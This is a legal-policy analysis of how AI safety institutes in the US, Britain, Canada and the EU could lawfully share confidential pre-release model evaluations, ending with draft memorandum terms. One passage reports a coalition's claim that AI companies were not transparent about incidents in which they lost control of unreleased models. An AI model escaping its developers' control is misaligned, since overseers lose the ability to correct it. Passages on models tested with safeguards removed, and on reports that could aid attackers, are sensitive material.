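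*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, kept testing voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". That access would be subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that wants an enforceable promise of secrecy needs it in a contract.

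Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first testing agreements with the institute in 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls each one a memorandum of understanding. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, and a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. The new agreements build on earlier ones that Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes as voluntary.

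By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model can do without them. A report on such a test could help both attackers and competitors. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

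NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing but no foreign recipients, and it does not include the agreements' terms. Earlier statements were more specific. According to MeriTalk, the American institute planned in 2024 to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback jointly with its British partner, which had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results. NIST (2025) reports that the two institutes later found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems through joint evaluations, and that both companies published accounts of the improvements they made.

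The developers took part in this joint work, so the institutes had little need to exchange company secrets without the owners' knowledge. But if a developer wanted a report to stay in Washington, the Trade Secrets Act would require CAISI to have either the developer's consent or legal authority to send it abroad.

### Whether a research statute protects the results

CAISI might be able to protect companies' confidential information under an existing statute, without a law of its own. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets federal laboratories, including NIST, sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. Under paragraph (c)(7), a laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner in such an agreement. It may also protect its own results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had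 the company supplied them. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a* summarises both rules.

The second rule would help CAISSI most because it could cover a whole evaluation, while Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers only part of an American agency's own analysis. Congress wrote the rule before 2009, so it can qualify under Exemption 3 without citing that exemption. But the rule takes its definition of confidential information from Exemption 4, so CAISSI would still have to show that a list of a model's weaknesses was commercial.

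Outsiders cannot tell whether the testing agreements qualify as cooperative research agreements without seeing the terms. Under the statute, the laboratory in such an agreement contributes staff, facilities or other resources, and the company contributes resources towards specified research. A developer that supplies an unreleased model for NIST's evaluators to study seems to fit. The title "memorandum" would not rule it out, because the statute defines these agreements by what the parties do. But NIST required organisations joining its AI safety consortium to sign agreements expressly under this statute, so a court might conclude that NIST chose a different form for the testing agreements on purpose.

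Even if the statute applies, it does little to help CAISSI exchange information with other governments. It has no exception for foreign authorities, so it restricts what CAISSI can send them and does not serve as a gateway. It would protect a report from the British institute only if that institute had joined the research agreement.

CAISSI's position within the government is also changing. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The move could change which rules apply to a foreign report they hold. The Commerce Department's rules on subpoenas cover Commerce employees, and the Freedom of Information Act does not reach the President's closest advisers, though it does reach some White House offices. A foreign institute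 would therefore need to ask which office will hold its report. It should also expect interest from Congress, which began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing its evaluations, as Burke reports.

### Britain and Canada

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government department for science and technology. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act restricts what financial regulators may disclose, but no similar statute binds the institute's staff. The institute therefore needs no statutory gateway to send a report abroad, although a contract or a duty of confidence to the developer may still prevent it from doing so.

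The lack of a secrecy statute is a disadvantage when someone requests the institute's records, because it cannot use the exemption for information that another enactment protects. It can still use section 27 for foreign governments' confidences and section 41 for breaches of confidence. Three other exemptions may also apply:

- Section 23 covers information that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, with no public interest test.
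- Section 24 covers information that national security requires the government to withhold, subject to that test.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, also subject to the test.

Section 41 could protect a developer's technical details or an American report, but not the British institute's own findings. To withhold those, the institute would probably use section 43, or section 24 if the findings could help an attacker. The requester could then argue that the public interest favours release. The institute can therefore promise only to try to prevent disclosure.

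The Canadian government launched its AI institute within its industry department in November 2024. The institute can make a firmer promise because section 13 of the Access to Information Act obliges the department to withhold information that foreign governments share in confidence. Section 20 protects companies' trade secrets and confidential technical information. But part of the institute's research programme runs through CIFAR, a research charity. Passing a foreign report to researchers there would be onward disclosure, so the sender would have reason to require that the institute get its consent first.

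On 13 October 2026 the British and Canadian governments renewed their AI partnership, which dates from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they say they will improve information-sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Canada will also hold regular exchanges about what advanced models can do and how to test them, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

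The announcement is a statement of intentions and creates no new legal protection, but the choice of channel could still have legal consequences. Section 23 would probably protect a Canadian report absolutely if it reached the British institute through GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. If the Canadians emailed it directly, the institute might have to argue that the public interest favours withholding it. Intelligence channels also have secure systems and cleared staff, but they suit urgent warnings better than long technical reports that many engineers need to read. A staff exchange might work better for those reports.

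### The EU AI Office and Article 78

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and exercises powers that the AI Act gives the Commission. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers concern models on the EU market, so they give the office much less leverage over a model not yet released there.

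Unlike the other three bodies, the AI Office also works under a secrecy rule written for AI. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, particularly trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure. They must also delete it once they no longer need it, which protects developers from later leaks and demands.

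Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep information confidential "in accordance with Union or national law", so it does not exempt the AI Office from the EU's rules on public access to documents. A journalist could still request a report that the Office received from abroad.

Paragraph 5 is a statutory gateway. It lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" with which they have concluded confidentiality arrangements "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements.

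The test in paragraph 5 looks easier to pass than the equivalence test in EU banking law, but it is also vaguer. The paragraph gives no one the job of assessing foreign laws, which the European Banking Authority does for bank supervisors. It also sets no rules on later use or onward disclosure, so the parties would have to put those limits in the arrangement. The word "arrangements" seems wide enough to include a non-binding memorandum, but a memorandum could hardly guarantee confidentiality by itself, so the Commission would presumably have to examine the recipient's own secrecy and records laws.

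The Commission does not appear to have announced any arrangement under paragraph 5. Before negotiating one with the British or American institute, it would have to decide whether a body that only tests models is a "regulatory authority", a term the Act does not define. The EU's medical devices regulation uses nearly the same words, and there they naturally describe agencies such as the FDA, which approve and police products. The two institutes do neither. Recital 167, which explains the purpose of the secrecy rules, does not help, because it refers to cooperation between authorities at Union and national level.

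One can reasonably argue for a broader reading, because the gateway is meant to let authorities that deal with AI risks compare what they know, and in many countries a testing institute knows the most. The Commission could also make the arrangement with the institute's parent department. The US Commerce Department, for instance, administers export controls and is plainly a regulator for some purposes. But a developer whose secrets went to CAISI by this route could object that the department does not regulate AI models in the sense the Act intends.

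Paragraph 4 is another possible route because it preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". On its natural reading, it keeps powers that other laws confer without creating new ones, so the AI Office would be taking a risk if it relied on it to send a developer's secrets outside the EU.

For now, the AI Office can promise a foreign institute, such as Britain's, that it has a legal duty to protect the reports it receives. Without an arrangement under paragraph 5, however, it would probably need the developer's consent to send a report in return.

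### The pause in British access

In September 2026 the British institute temporarily lost access to some new American models. According to Habtoor Research, the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive on 12 June ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos and Fable 5. The restriction covered the governments of close allies, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. By July the American government had changed course again, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such unpredictability was a barrier to international cooperation.

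Stan cites Politico's report of 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

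Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, offering it only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government to expand access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Pathfounders' *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI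 and Google DeepMind. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented to Reuters, so the public evidence for the reversal is mostly The Telegraph's reporting.

The underlying policy also remained unclear. The White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two days after the Telegraph report, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still uncertain whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It might, since the June executive order describes American access as coming before release to other partners.

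As far as is publicly known, nobody broke a legal obligation in this episode. The developers had voluntarily let Britain test their models and could stop. The White House could ask them to stop, and they could in principle refuse. But the Commerce Department had used its export control powers against Anthropic only three months earlier, and a company in that position might reasonably treat a request as a warning.

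The British institute had no legal claim against either of them, and Britain relied on a minister's lobbying. The lobbying seems to have worked within about three weeks of the first reports, faster than most legal proceedings. But it worked because the US government chose to change its position, and the government could change it again.

Stronger secrecy laws in Britain might not have prevented the pause. The official who explained the request wanted time to protect American systems first, and did not accuse the British institute of leaking anything. Even when a promise of confidentiality removes one reason for refusing to share, a government may still refuse for another.

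While the British institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, its best substitute would have been CAISSI's report on the model, if CAISSI had written one. But CAISSI was part of the administration that had asked developers to hold back their models, and no known agreement required it to share its findings with the British institute.

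## Which legal form would suit an AI institute without statutory powers

AI institutes like A's and B's could exchange confidential reports under a memorandum, supported by either the developer's written consent or a short protective statute. They could also send the reports through a body that already has legal powers or through classified channels, or their governments could conclude a binding agreement.

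### Four options compared

| Option | Whom it binds | Protection against compelled disclosure | Remedy for a leak | Time needed | Who can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum and developer's consent | Nobody, unless the developer also has a contract with the recipient | General exemptions only | Suspension of the exchange, or damages under a contract | Weeks or months | The institutes and the developer |
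| Memorandum and protective statute | The recipient, under its own country's law | Strong, with whatever exceptions the legislature chooses | Suspension, and any penalties in the statute | Probably years | The institutes, once the legislature has acted |
| Body with powers, or classified channels | The officials who handle the material | Strong in some countries, but only for material that qualifies | Discipline or prosecution | Days, if the channel exists | The regulator or intelligence agency |
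| Binding agreement | The states | Depends on domestic law, though disclosure may breach the agreement | A claim by one state against the other | Probably years | The governments |

The times are rough estimates. The competition agreements between the United States and Australia and between the EU and Switzerland each took several years.

The main weakness of relying on consent is that the developer can veto a damaging report. A's institute can reduce this problem by getting consent in the original testing agreement, before anyone knows the results. The agreement would let the institute send any report to a short list of foreign institutes. The developer could still refuse to sign, or insist on a shorter list for its next model, but it could no longer block an individual report because it was embarrassing.

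The developer could also sign an enforceable confidentiality agreement directly with B's institute, or send B its own copy of the report so that A's institute need not disclose anything. Outside auditors may make this easier, because a developer could share an auditor's report with several institutes at once. The White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A government could still ask a developer not to share a report, as the White House did with British access to new models in September.

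A protective statute could be a single section. The American laws on foreign securities and banking records are possible models, but they apply only if the sender has its own secrecy law. A law for AI institutes should instead protect any report that a foreign institute supplied in confidence under a written arrangement, from subpoenas as well as records requests.

The statute would have to define the material it protects. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, contains a definition drafters could adapt. It covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour, or learning how to manipulate the system, in order to undermine its security or that of a connected system. The parts of a report that describe such techniques need the longest protection.

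Sending a report through another body works only if the report falls within that body's purposes. A financial regulator might be able to receive a report on a model that banks use to approve loans, but not one on a model's ability to design a pathogen. Classified channels suit the pathogen report better, and an existing general security agreement might cover it. However, the engineers who could fix the model may not have the clearances to read the report.

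A binding agreement is the only option that commits the whole state, including its legislature. It is also the only one the institutes could not arrange themselves, even with the developer's help.

### Would a statute add more than a treaty?

The argument for a protective statute has three premises:

- An institute can promise only as much secrecy as its own country's law allows.
- General exemptions leave some of what institutes exchange unprotected.
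- A statute can close those gaps directly, whereas a treaty usually needs a statute to give it effect in domestic law.

If all three are true, a statute protects a foreign report better than a treaty does.

The premise about promises is true of documents that B's institute holds when a demand arrives. But the institute can often provide more secrecy than the law guarantees by holding fewer documents, for example if its staff read the report at A's offices and take no copy. Routine deletion has a similar effect, but the institute must set the schedule in advance. In Britain, for example, destroying a record to prevent its release is a crime once someone has requested it. The premise also needs qualifying for countries such as the Netherlands, where courts can apply some treaty clauses directly.

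The premise about gaps is more open to dispute. Canada, Australia and Britain already have disclosure exemptions for information that foreign governments share in confidence, and American courts have read the exemption for commercial information more broadly since 2019. There also seems to be no public case of anyone forcing an AI institute to release a foreign partner's report. On this evidence, the gaps may be too small to need a new statute.

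This objection is largely right for records requests in Canada and Australia. It is weaker for Britain, because of the public interest test, and weakest for the United States, which has no general exemption for foreign governments' confidences. The lack of public cases offers little reassurance, because the oldest institutes date only from 2023 and have probably exchanged few reports without the developers' involvement. In all four countries, general exemptions from records laws also give little protection against subpoenas and legislative demands.

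If the institutes want secrecy, a statute is more useful than a treaty because country B's officials and judges can apply it directly. A treaty's one advantage here is that country B might be in breach of it if its legislature later repealed the protection, whereas nothing in international law would prevent country B from repealing an ordinary statute.

A protective statute does little to secure a reliable supply of reports for the institutes, as the pause in British access to American models suggests. A treaty obliging the United States to share its findings might have given the British institute a substitute for the tests it could not run. But governments seldom accept such a duty without exceptions, and an AI agreement would almost certainly let either side refuse on public interest grounds, as the competition agreement between the United States and Australia does.

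The argument therefore favors a statute for protecting reports that another institute is willing to send, but institutes need not wait for one. They can sign a memorandum now and write it so that a later statute could apply to it, just as a memorandum can bring foreign securities records under American statutory protection. To make this possible, they should record in writing that each report is confidential and which institute supplied it.

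### Three American proposals

Three bills or drafts in the US House of Representatives would give the American AI institute a statutory basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, helped write all three. They differ in how they treat confidential information and foreign partners.

| | American Leadership in AI Act (April 2026) | Great American AI Act draft (early June 2026) | H.R. 9363 (late June 2026) |
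|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts companies' information from records requests | Not in its section on the institute | Yes | Yes |
| Bars regulators from using that information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work with foreign institutes | General collaboration | Joint testing work and sharing of best practices | Sharing of information and exchanges of staff |
| Duration of the institute's provisions | Six years | Three years | Five years |

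The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced with Representative Ted Lieu, would not require companies to share proprietary information with the institute. If a company shared some, no government body in the United States could use it to regulate that company. But the section on the institute contains no exemption from public records law, so the institute would have to rely on existing exemptions to refuse a journalist's request for the information.

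#### The Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its proposed section 5304(d) would require the institute to get a "covered entity's" consent before making public any information the entity gave it for the institute's work. Because the section cites Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, the institute would not have to prove that a developer's technical details were commercial to withhold them.

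However, the section would probably not protect a report from a foreign institute. A covered entity must have shown that it can develop or evaluate advanced AI, and it must be a private or nonprofit body, a group of private bodies, or a group that combines nonprofit, public and private bodies. A government institute acting alone is none of these. It might qualify by submitting its report jointly with a company and a charity, but Congress probably did not intend that.

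The protection applies to information the institute receives, but it is unclear whether it covers information the institute produces. If the institute discovers a weakness by testing a developer's model, a journalist could argue that the developer never "provided" that finding. The institute could reply that the finding came from a model the developer had supplied in confidence. The drafters could settle this by extending the exemption to evaluations based on protected information.

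The draft also does not clearly authorise the institute to send companies' secrets abroad. The institute would support red-teaming (adversarial testing) with allies, share best practices with them and coordinate on building test environments. It would also work with foreign counterparts on research and testing standards. A lawyer could argue that these duties implicitly authorise some confidential transfers, but sharing a method for testing models is very different from sharing a developer's training techniques, and an official at risk of prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act would want clearer wording.

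Other parts of the draft do not fill this gap:

- Section 111 would require developers to report serious safety incidents. The institute would have to restrict access to staff who need the reports, but the section contains no express exemption from records requests.
- Section 112 would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors. It exempts their reports from the Freedom of Information Act without citing Exemption 3 specifically, so a requester might challenge the exemption.
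- Section 401 would create a programme for testing AI systems. Only the company that contributed confidential information and the programme's staff could see it, which would rule out sending it to a foreign institute.
- Section 411 would have officials form coalitions on technical standards with governments that protect intellectual property adequately. Its provisions on sharing information concern standards, research and protecting technology, not a particular company's test results.

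State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and audit reports, but no similar provision covers foreign institutes. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office also does not mention any power to send confidential reports abroad.

#### The bill the House Science Committee approved

The bill that the committee approved on 25 June deals with foreign institutes more directly. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the institute's director "share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with a similar institute in another country, unless that country is a foreign adversary. This provision could be the statutory gateway that CAISSI lacks.

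The bill would provide a very loose legal basis for exchange, because it does not require a written agreement, any test of the recipient's secrecy law, or limits on use and onward disclosure. The rule against making companies' information public would still apply, but it would not prevent confidential transfers. The institute might therefore be able to send a developer's secrets to dozens of countries without asking. The developer could insist on a consent clause in its testing agreement or, since testing would remain voluntary, refuse to take part.

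H.R. 9363 might also protect reports from abroad. It defines a covered entity as any "entity or consortium of entities" with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate the AI systems the bill covers. The British institute could fit that definition, and its reports would help the American institute evaluate models. But the bill does not specify whether "entity" includes a foreign government body, which one added sentence could clarify.

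The gateway in H.R. 9363 might not cover exchanges with the EU AI Office. The bill allows sharing with institutes "similar to" the American one, which it expressly gives no regulatory powers. The AI Office is a regulator, so it may not be similar enough. In the other direction, Article 78 of the EU AI Act permits exchanges with foreign "regulatory authorities", and the American institute would not be one.

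The new section would also expire five years after enactment, and it has no rule for information received before then. A journalist could request the files the day after it expires. The equivalent section in the Great American AI Act draft would last three years. Both sections need a sentence that keeps this information confidential after they expire, as the competition agreement between the United States and Australia does for information exchanged before termination.

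The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* summarises the adopted amendments, which concerned standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that conduct AI research. None dealt with confidentiality. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. The amount matters because secure systems and staff to answer legal demands are expensive. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed the bill as in committee in late August, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it.

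#### Later bills

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

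By early December, three stronger proposals were before Congress: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models.

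An institute that gained statutory powers would probably qualify as a regulatory authority under Article 78, which would make exchanges with the EU easier. It would also need stronger confidentiality rules, because companies that must hand over information cannot protect themselves by refusing. The statute granting those powers would therefore be a good opportunity to add a gateway and protection for foreign reports.

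### Objections to more secrecy

A protective statute could hide failures that the public needs to know about. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders, arguing that AI companies have not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI 2026). The coalition said that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what these models can do, and called for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations. On this view, a disclosure exemption covering everything a developer gives an institute would make the lack of transparency worse.

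The objection is strongest against open-ended exemptions. Neither the Great American AI Act draft nor H.R. 9363 releases a company's information after a fixed period or lets the institute publish it over the company's objection to warn the public. Under H.R. 9363, the institute may publish its evaluations but does not have to. A better statute would protect technical details and instructions for exploiting a weakness, but require the institute to publish a summary of its findings after a set time. Some developers might then share less voluntarily, but the public has little reason to support confidential testing if it never learns whether the tests led to safer models.

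The bar on regulatory use is meant to help companies speak more openly to a testing institute, by assuring them that a regulator cannot use what they say against them. But under both texts, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the related activity. If a developer told the institute that its model helps users commit fraud, the Federal Trade Commission could not rely on that disclosure, even to order the developer to fix the problem.

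The bar does not expressly stop a regulator from discovering the same facts independently. The developer could still claim that the investigation began with a tip from the institute, and neither text explains how a court should decide such a dispute. A company might even report a problem to the institute early to make later enforcement harder. The Great American AI Act draft adds to the uncertainty because it also has the institute refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General for enforcement. It does not explain how these referrals fit with the bar when the developer supplied the evidence.

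State regulators would lose the most under that draft. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which cites a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States could still apply their general consumer laws, but not by using information a developer had given the institute.

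The bar also does not mention foreign governments. If the American institute sent a developer's information to a foreign partner, regulators in the partner's country could use it to fine the developer unless the two institutes had agreed otherwise. Developers would have good reason to resist such transfers.

A narrower rule would address both concerns. It would bar regulators from using the developer's own disclosures as evidence for a penalty. They could still use the disclosures to prevent serious harm, and they could obtain the same facts through their own powers. The developer would have to show that a regulator had relied on protected information. The institutes could apply a similar rule to each other's reports.

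### Draft terms for A's and B's institutes

The terms below are for the first option, a memorandum with the developer's consent, which A's and B's institutes could adopt now. The memorandum should state that it creates no legal obligation. The developer should consent in the testing agreement and sign a separate, binding confidentiality agreement with B's institute that incorporates these terms. The developer could then seek damages for a leak even though A's institute could not.

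American and British records laws generally give an authority 20 working days to answer a request, so B's institute can usually give 10 working days' notice before it releases anything. The deletion date should be set when the report arrives, so that nobody can accuse B's institute of destroying the report to avoid answering a request.

1. Purpose. B's institute will use the report only to understand and reduce risks from the model it describes and from closely related models. It will not use the report to develop a competing model, or as evidence for a penalty against the developer.

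2. Named readers. Only the people listed in an annex may read the report, and each will first sign a personal confidentiality undertaking that continues after they leave the institute. They will read any instructions for defeating the model's safeguards at A's offices and will not copy them. B's institute will tell A's institute if a reader takes a job with an AI developer.

3. Onward disclosure. B's institute will not give the report, or a summary that identifies the model, to any other body without written consent from A's institute and the developer. This includes other ministries, contractors and outside researchers. If the report reveals an imminent danger to life, B's institute may tell the authority best able to prevent it what that authority needs to know, and will inform A's institute and the developer at the same time. Twelve months after receiving the report, either institute may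 publish a summary that leaves out trade secrets and instructions for exploiting weaknesses.

4. Notice of demands. If anyone makes a legally enforceable demand for the report, B's institute will inform A's institute and the developer within two working days. Unless the law requires faster action, it will wait at least ten working days before disclosing anything. A's institute will use the first five to identify the passages that need protection and explain why. B's institute will claim every exemption and privilege that reasonably applies, and release no more than the law requires. It will ask a court for a protective order and a legislative committee for a private reading.

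5. Return or deletion. B's institute will return or delete every copy 12 months after receiving the report, unless A's institute agrees to a later date. If a demand is pending or the law requires B's institute to keep a copy, it will store that copy separately and delete it as soon as the law allows. It will confirm in writing what it has deleted and what it still holds.

6. Breach. If B's institute learns or suspects that someone has disclosed the report without permission, it will inform A's institute and the developer within 24 hours. It will block further access, identify any other files at risk and report the cause within 30 days. If it finds evidence of a crime, it will refer the case to prosecutors. A's institute may stop sending reports immediately, and will resume once an outside expert acceptable to both institutes confirms that B's institute has corrected the fault. The confidentiality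 terms will continue to apply to reports already sent, even if either institute ends the memorandum.
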